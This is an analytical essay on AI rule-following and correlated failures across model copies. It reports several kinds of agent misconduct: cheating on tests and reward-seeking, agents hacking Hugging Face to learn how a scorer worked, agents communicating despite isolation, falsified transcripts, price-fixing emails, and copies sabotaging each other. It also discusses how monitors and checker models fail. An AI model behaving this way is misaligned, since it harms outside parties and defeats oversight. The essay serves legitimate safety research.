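Tests of finished models show a wide spread. *Instrumental Choices* found that the rate of shortcuts ranged from zero to about 17% across models, and two other studies from 2026 found larger differences.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The instructions mentioned a regulation about certified suppliers, and the researchers varied its wording, the fine and the pressure from managers and colleagues. Overall, models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Six of them show how the reasons differed:

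| Model | Rule says "requires", no fine mentioned | Rule says "requires", small fine and unlikely audit | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

GPT-OSS-120B looks like an unconditional rule-follower, and Grok followed the rule when it was worded as a command. Gemini does not seem to be purely calculating, because it always complied when no fine was mentioned. A purely calculating agent would have been at least as ready to break the rule in that condition as under the small fine. That fine was $2,400, the same as the saving from the cheapest supplier, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule paid on average. Mentioning a fine seems to have led Gemini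 to treat the prohibition as something it could pay to break. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

The overall range somewhat exaggerates rule-breaking, because some conditions explicitly made certification optional. It also reflects differences between companies' training methods, so it doesn't measure chance variation. Still, neither standard safety tests nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how well a model would comply. The poor predictive value of those descriptions supports the critics' reply.

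Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied models running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models' assigned goal was to make a profit, and their instructions did not mention honesty. The researchers used a language model and the simulator's records to check 2,583 emails for false claims, manipulation, threats and price-fixing. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.5% to 38.1%. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to agree on the price of crisps and water.

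Only 12.6% of emails were misaligned, but 74.7% of agents sent at least one misaligned email during the year. Agents sent about 33 emails each on average. If every agent had sent 33 and each email had carried the same independent 12.6% risk, nearly 99% of agents would have sent a misaligned one. The lower observed figure suggests that misaligned emails were concentrated in certain agents or circumstances, although some of the gap may exist because some agents wrote fewer emails than others.

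The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after an agent had received one from the same competitor, and 1.58 times as high when the agent was short of stock. The first pattern resembles the behavior of people who keep a rule only while others keep it. The data cannot establish the cause, because a long argument over supplies could produce dishonest emails on both sides.

### Selection by observed conduct

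Defenders of the optimistic argument reply that a developer who doesn't trust a training recipe can train several models, test them and release the best, an option parents don't have with children.

A model that follows rules only when doing so earns approval may pass the tests. Suppose that 15 of 100 training runs produced models that broke rules openly, and another 5 produced models of this calculating kind. Ordinary tests might remove the 15 but none of the 5.

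Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to look for such models. They call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse.

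They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
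|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more honest than the early one if it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest if it did not. A tester who saw only the 9% would have preferred the late version. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on some other coding and alignment tasks. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

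These results resemble the case of the prudent bookkeeper, who is honest when the auditors are due. But all the o3 versions came from one run, so we can't tell from them how many runs would turn out this way. They also lacked safety training, so they are weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, but it suggests that such training does not inevitably produce reward-seeking.

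A model can also pass tests without hiding anything from its testers. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The model then gave sensible advice on making money, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Testers who did not ask about the sea would have missed the problem.

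In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a way to measure the pressures that affect which traits training spreads. Their framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward in any task, whereas a habit such as always testing one's code earns it only in coding tasks. *Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches the same conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at first.

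This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks. The prediction is easier to test than most claims about human conscience. A developer could train small models on either narrow or varied tasks, using several random seeds for each, and apply the test of opposite beliefs to every model. Comparing the results across seeds and between the two groups would show how much the outcome depends on chance and on the choice of tasks.

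## What a small failure rate means across many copies

A developer may deploy the model from its chosen training run as millions of copies that together handle a billion tasks a day. The harm from a small failure rate depends on whether failures occur at random across the tasks or come from a fault that every copy shares.

### When tasks fail independently

Suppose each task has the same small chance *p* of going wrong, whatever happens in the other tasks. Across *N* tasks, the expected number of failures is *Np*. The chance that every task goes well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is:

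1 − (1 − p)^N

For a failure rate of one in a million tasks, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

If the copies together did a billion tasks a day, they would fail about 1,000 times a day. The number would stay between 900 and 1,100 on almost every day, so a company could budget for these failures much as a bank budgets for card fraud. Averaging one failure a day would require a failure rate of one in a billion.

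### What a clean test shows

Such a low rate is hard to confirm before release. If the true failure rate per task is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/n.

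A thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion tasks a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

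Even three million tests would not be enough if they differed from real use. The late version of o3 described earlier usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. No number of tests under that belief would have shown how it behaved when it believed the opposite.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues learned more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, even when that probability was tiny. Testers usually send each query once and note whether the answer was bad. A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad answer and another with a one-in-a-million chance would probably both look safe if sent once, but the first is a much clearer warning.

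The more queries testers try, the more likely the worst of them is to produce a bad answer. Jones and colleagues found that this chance often rises in a regular way. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from six to four. Under the pattern the researchers use, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers estimate the rate of change from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

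The method was tested on queries that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but too rough to certify a very low failure rate. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

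Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They gave it multiple-choice questions and varied its standing instructions, for example by making it a health assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. An answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

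The method assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones, so it could miss a new kind of attack or a new use of the model. The researchers tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### When the fault is in the shared weights

Suppose that one training run in 100 produces a model without a certain constraint, and that every copy of such a model fails. If a developer trains one model and runs a million copies, there is a 1% chance that all million fail for lack of the constraint. Among a million people who each independently have a 1% chance of lacking it, about 10,000 would lack it.

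| | A million people | A million copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that fail | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual result | 10,000, give or take 100 | None |
| Chance that none fail | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that all fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The averages are the same, but which population is more dangerous depends on how many individuals it takes to cause serious harm. If one failure is enough, the people are more dangerous, because some of them will almost certainly fail, while probably none of the copies will. If serious harm takes 50,000 individuals acting at once, the copies are more dangerous, because they have a 1% chance of exceeding that number, while the people will practically never reach it.

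Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Copies of a faulty model get different tasks and choose their words partly at random, so some may fail while others do not. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. If each copy has a probability *p* of failing, the variance of the share that fails is:

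p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Each copy adds its own variation, p(1 − p), and each pair of copies adds shared variation, ρp(1 − p). A large population has far more pairs than copies, so the shared part dominates. As *N* grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so the variance of the fraction of copies that fail never falls below ρp(1 − p).

With a 1% chance of failure per copy, the standard deviation of the failing share is:

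| Correlation ρ | 100 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Even a small correlation between copies' failures removes most of the benefit of having many copies. When the correlation ρ is 0.1, a million copies average out their failures no better than ten independent copies would (1/ρ = 10).

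A correlation of about 0.1 between failures can easily arise. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty model breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks. The overall chance of failure in any one task is then 0.1%, but across a billion tasks, the likely results are either no failures or about 100 million.

Such a fault would at least be easy to find, because the results from testing one copy apply to all of them. Fifty ordinary test tasks would expose it 99.5% of the time. A shared fault is much harder to find if it appears only in circumstances the testers did not think of. One of Evans's models, for example, gave dangerous advice only about the maritime industry.

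### How often AI systems fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two AI agents failed on the same simulated shop and finance jobs, such as totalling an order or applying a refund policy. The first agent handed its work to the second, and a program checked both against fixed rules. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a fairly small language model, while the researchers varied the second agent's model.

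| Second agent's model | When at least one failed, share of jobs on which both did | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 0.92 |
| Different model, same company | 74% | 0.75 |
| Different model, different company | 79% | 0.82 |

When both agents ran on the same model, one failed on 39.4% of the jobs and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of jobs. Both actually failed on 36.3%, so the second copy gave very little protection against the first one's errors.

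Identical weights only partly explain why copies fail together, since different models also tended to fail together. Some jobs are probably hard for any small model, and bad work from the first agent could make the second fail. But copies of the same model also failed together in set-ups where they could not see each other's work. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the correlation in all three set-ups tested, and using a model from another company made no consistent further difference. Most of these jobs tested competence, so the correlation could be quite different for a moral constraint.

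Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues in which models made errors together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That figure comes from classical machine-learning methods, such as a random forest, used on data about network intrusions and hospital readmissions, so it does not measure how often copies of a language model fail together.

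A multiplier like this would not apply to rare failures anyway. If two systems each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have correlation ρ, they fail together 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p times as often as they would if independent. The two copies of Mistral Small failed so often that their multiplier was only about 2.5, despite a correlation of 0.92. With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.6, the multiplier would be about 60.

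The correlation between pairs of agents does not determine how larger groups behave. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two cases in which three agents each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together equally often. All three succeed together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of teams of AI agents, also uses a single correlation, ρ, but acknowledges that real systems may be more complicated.

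### Shared behaviour in a simulated market

Correlated behaviour can help when it is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset in which some traders were AIs and the rest bought and sold at random. The AI traders received a signal of the asset's true value, and the price stayed closer to that value when there were more of them.

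The researchers then gave all the AI traders the same eight comments in each round, with the claim that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was an AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. The comments also included instructions to act on the lower value, so some of this error may reflect obedience more than bad judgement. Each condition had only three repetitions, and real markets are more complicated. But the experiment shows that correlated failure can come from shared information as well as shared weights, so different models could also fail together.

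In another test, Ross and colleagues compared how seven models responded to 64 market scenarios, after removing the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. What remained was more similar in pairs of more capable models, but this link is uncertain because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. Having the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models could remove only about half of a single model's variance, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5.

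Mixing different models can still reduce shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two answers together. Models whose answers had less structure in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The average correlation between diversity and shared errors was only −0.22, after controlling for similarity in meaning and ability. Voting teams of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams.

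Large numbers of agents have also misbehaved together outside controlled experiments on correlation. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of 533 agents active on a shared message board during the main part of the attack joined in. The agents ran on more than one model and could communicate, so they may have influenced one another as well as shared a fault.

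### Safety methods that fail together

Developers often combine several safety methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is still 10%.

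A single weakness shared by all ten methods can undo most of the benefit of combining them. If a condition that defeats all ten has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, and adding an eleventh method with the same weakness would not lower it below 1%.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods take relatively few resources to use with current models: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging a piece of work were nearly as hard as doing it.

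Dung and Mai thought other combinations looked better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai judged that the two methods have mostly different weaknesses, although both could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. They call their analysis exploratory. It is based on their reading of the research, and they did not measure how often the methods fail together.

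Evidence about safety can have the same problem. Some developers hope AI agents will do much of the research on aligning later models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that shared weights and training may make the agents' mistakes more correlated than those of human researchers. If copies of one model produce a hundred reassuring studies, all could contain the same error. Someone who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident that the next model was safe.

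### Do rare failures dominate the risk?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argued that "tail risks dominate at scale", so near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. Part of the argument is that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of tasks. Großmann adds that an AI system able to copy itself could spread a single failure widely, and that competition may favour systems that perform well over systems that stay aligned. In that case, the failure rate might not stay small.

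One reply is that most single failures are minor and correctable. If a customer-service agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can complain and the company can pay. Großmann accepts that many uses do not require perfect behaviour. People also make mistakes. If human staff broke a rule in one task in 10,000, they would break it 100,000 times in a billion tasks, while an AI system with a failure rate of one in a million would break it 1,000 times.

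The arithmetic alone cannot settle this disagreement because it leaves out the share of failures that are serious, which Großmann does not estimate. At 1,000 failures a day, one catastrophe per million failures would mean a catastrophe about every three years, while one per billion would mean one about every 2,700 years. The argument is therefore a good reason to study rare failures, but it does not establish that they dominate the risk.

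Experience so far does not settle it either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. That gives some support to the view that most failures are milder, but a company can rank only the failures it has found. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, even a full year without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three a year.

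Correction also takes time, and a serious failure may leave none. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. In alignment, a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error.

The reply works best for independent failures and worst for a fault in shared weights, where minor failures can add up quickly. Overcharging one customer by $5 is a small, easily corrected mistake. If a million copies each did it ten times a day, they would overcharge customers by $50 million a day. A developer who had assumed that failures were independent would not have planned for this.

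## Whether human-style containment would work on AI copies

Societies can limit the harm rule-breakers do when the rule-breakers are few, act separately, and have no more power than other people. The authorities must also be able to identify them, stop them in time, and remain independent of them. All of these conditions could fail for copies of an AI model, though developers have means of control that no police force has.

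The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful real case. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat on the test.

### Few rule-breakers, acting separately

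OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a message board. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, at most a few percent of all those launched. That share was low mainly because few agents had reached the board. Among those that had, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had found a way in.

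Police who know that 3% of a town's residents steal can expect a similar number next year, but a developer who knows that 3% of its AI agents misbehave could see that number jump if more of them met the same temptation. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. If a technical fault made every task impossible for a day, a very large number of agents could suddenly start cheating.

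Copies of an AI can act alike without finding one another or agreeing on a plan, which people who want to break a rule together usually have to do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 of which gave their version of the code the same name. In a pricing experiment, competing agents matched one another's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed every private channel. In another, agents jammed a system of limited capacity by sending it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted only 117, and this didn't require any agent to intend harm.

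Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and will run on models from more than one company. Copies of the same model do not automatically cooperate, either. When the researchers told three copies to rewrite the same program in three programming languages, the copies soon treated one another as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other's work.

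### Power and time to respond

A single copy usually has little power, since it runs on somebody else's computers and the owner can stop it. Large groups can do much more. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 Anthropic agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days, although the later team started with some of the earlier results. In the Hugging Face attack, the group reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

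Dependence is another source of power. The Mexican government released Ovidio Guzmán because holding him would have led to too many deaths. A hospital that relied on copies of one model might hesitate to switch them off for a similar reason, even if the copies threatened nobody.

On July 4, OpenAI had an early warning of that month's attack when heavy activity by agents caused an outage. The company paused some of its tests, fixed the weakness and erased the messages agents had left for one another. It restarted the tests on July 7, and within a day agents were communicating again by another route. The fix had closed one route without changing what the agents were trying to do.

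The main attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Most of the agents had already stopped by then, probably because something outside their control had ended them. Two days is quick by the standards of a criminal investigation, but agents had already downloaded private data, which cannot be undone.

### Detection

Developers can record far more about a copy than the police can find out about a suspect. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they estimate that these covered over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. But many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the three investigators needed AI agents to read them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not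 rule out better-hidden ones.

Anthropic points out that agents have "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. Exclusion is also little deterrent to a copy that will stop running when its task ends. The model can have a reputation, however, and it is more informative than a person's. Customers who catch one copy being dishonest learn a good deal about all the others, far more than they would learn about other cashiers from catching a dishonest one.

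### When copies check other copies

In Byrnes's account of human institutions, honest officials find and remove most of the dishonest ones. If the officials were all copies of one model, a fault in its weights could affect them all.

Suppose that copies of a model break a rule 10,000 times in a million tasks, and that each checker misses 10% of violations. If checkers miss violations independently, each additional checker cuts the number that get through by 90%. If instead 30% of the violations look acceptable to every copy, because the checkers share the fault of the copies they check, those 3,000 violations get through no matter how many copies check them.

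| Number of checkers | Violations missed if checkers fail independently | Violations missed if 30% look acceptable to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,070 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,007 |

If the checkers share a fault, they miss at least 3,000 violations no matter how many checkers are used. They still catch most of the others, so they are worth having, but a developer who assumed they failed independently would think three checkers were about 300 times as effective as they are.

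A checker may miss a violation because it would have made the same mistake, or it may recognise the violation and let it pass. Many of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack described it in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task, but took part partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

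Wijk and colleagues had this problem when they analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

A checker that finds the decisive evidence may still fail to persuade the others. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision where the facts they all shared favored the wrong answer, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

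Human reviewers have different blind spots from AI copies, so they can catch some of what the copies miss. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that training a model to win human approval tends to remove only the mistakes people notice.

### What developers can do that societies cannot

A developer can present a model with the same temptation ten thousand times, changing one detail at a time, because each trial can start with a copy that has no memory of the others. An employer can tempt a bookkeeper with unguarded cash only a few times before the bookkeeper suspects a trap. Developers can add a further safeguard by choosing the best of several training runs.

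Uniformity then becomes an advantage. Suppose that 1% of training runs produce a model without a certain constraint, and that tests catch 80% of these models and never reject a model that has the constraint. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of lacking it. If 1% of people lacked the constraint and an employer could test them equally well, about 2,000 of every million who passed would still lack it. If a model that passed were copied a million times, there would be a 99.8% chance that every copy had the constraint. Where one bad actor could do enormous harm, the copies would be much safer than the people, as long as the tests also catch models that behave well only when they expect to be checked.

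Developers can also correct every copy they run at nearly the same time, faster than any court could change the conduct of a whole profession. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests had not stopped the release, but after users complained, OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days.

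Anthropic has made a milder correction to safeguards that run alongside a model. Its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* warned that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes steps to address customers' feedback about them. Both companies were correcting faults that customers could see and disliked. A fault that was rare or that benefited users would bring fewer complaints. A developer also can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

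A new version can also improve the conduct of every copy. Anthropic ran the experiment with conflicting programming instructions 120 times for each model. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one copy forced the others out or the copies never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one copy had locked the others out first.

Close supervision of a large team of agents is also feasible. In the Fermat experiment, one agent led 999 others, and they organised the work themselves. Each agent worked in a separate computing environment without internet access. Software checked every command and file edit before it took effect, which no employer could do for everything a thousand people did. A monitor later reviewed every action the agents took.

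But Martin calls this a "toy experiment", and the agents had little reason to break out. They were working on a theorem that mathematicians had already proved, and a computer could verify each step. The Hugging Face agents were under more pressure to cheat, because many of them could not complete their tasks honestly.

### Whether honesty needs a chance of being caught

Every form of containment depends on somebody being able to catch a rule-breaker and do something about it. An AI system much more powerful than people would have to behave well without that threat. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether a system with human-like motives would do so. He means a future AI that learns as the brain does, not today's language models.

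On the pessimistic side, Byrnes argues that people keep norms largely because they want approval and others might find out if they cheated. The thought of getting caught in a lie deters him because it could happen. A sufficiently capable AI could devise lies that nobody would detect. It could also win approval by manipulating people into admiring it. Humans, too, often behave badly once they have unchecked power or lose contact with other people.

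One reason for optimism is that people take pride in their honesty for its own sake. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect him to worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. Even if people do need an occasional risk of exposure to stay honest, designers might be able to find and change the mechanism responsible.

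Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive extreme differences in power, but only under certain conditions. People may take pride in a quality because those they admire value it, or because it grows out of something they already enjoy. Someone who hates being confused, for example, may come to take pride in getting things right and explaining them to others. Byrnes thinks the second kind is a better model for AI, because a system that sought the approval of people it admired would probably learn to seem honest before it became honest.

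Byrnes has not worked out how long human feedback should go on shaping such a system, and he finds both continuing it indefinitely and stopping it unacceptable. If the feedback continues, the system will eventually face situations in which people reward the wrong thing. If it stops, the system's understanding will keep changing, and the old lessons may no longer mean what they did.

To support the pessimistic side, researchers would have to show that power changes people, not only that ruthless people seek power. They could compare how leaders behaved before and after escaping accountability. Support for the optimistic side would have to come from people who kept commitments that required sacrifice for years while certain that nobody could expose or punish them. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Lee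 is a weak example, because he had to win elections and his government detained opponents without trial.

Experiments with lost wallets and dice are not much help, because the stakes are small and the participants have no power over the people they could cheat. Researchers could vary how likely an AI system thinks it is to be caught. If violations stayed rare as that chance fell to zero, that would support the optimistic side. If violations rose sharply as the chance neared zero, that would suggest the system's honesty had depended on a slim chance of getting caught.

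### One dominant model or several

Suppose again that each training run has a 1% chance of producing a model without the constraint. A society could give all its AI work to copies of one model, or split it equally among four models whose faults are independent.

| | One model | Four independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some copies lack the constraint | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance that at least half do | 1% | 0.06% |
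| Chance that all do | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

If a single faulty model could cause a catastrophe, using four models instead of one would make a catastrophe almost four times as likely. If a catastrophe required half of all copies, using four models would cut the risk by about 94%. Having several models also makes it easier to withdraw one, because the others can take over its work. A checker with different training is also less likely to share the fault it is looking for.

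But models from different developers may not be independent, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Sharing a developer made no significant difference in the comparison by Ross and colleagues, but the comparison was too small to rule out a moderate difference. In their simulated markets, two Claude models and a Gemini model always traded in the right direction when market commentary was neutral. When the commentary was misleading, the Claude models traded in the right direction 54% and 42% of the time, and the Gemini model 68%. Switching from Claude to Gemini would have reduced the error in this case but left much of it.

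Four models can share a fault, just as safety methods can share a weakness. If the chance of a fault common to all four is 0.5%, the risk of total failure stays at 0.5% or more, which is at least half the risk with a single model. If the link Ross and colleagues found between capability and similarity holds more widely, using models from more developers will give less protection as the models improve.
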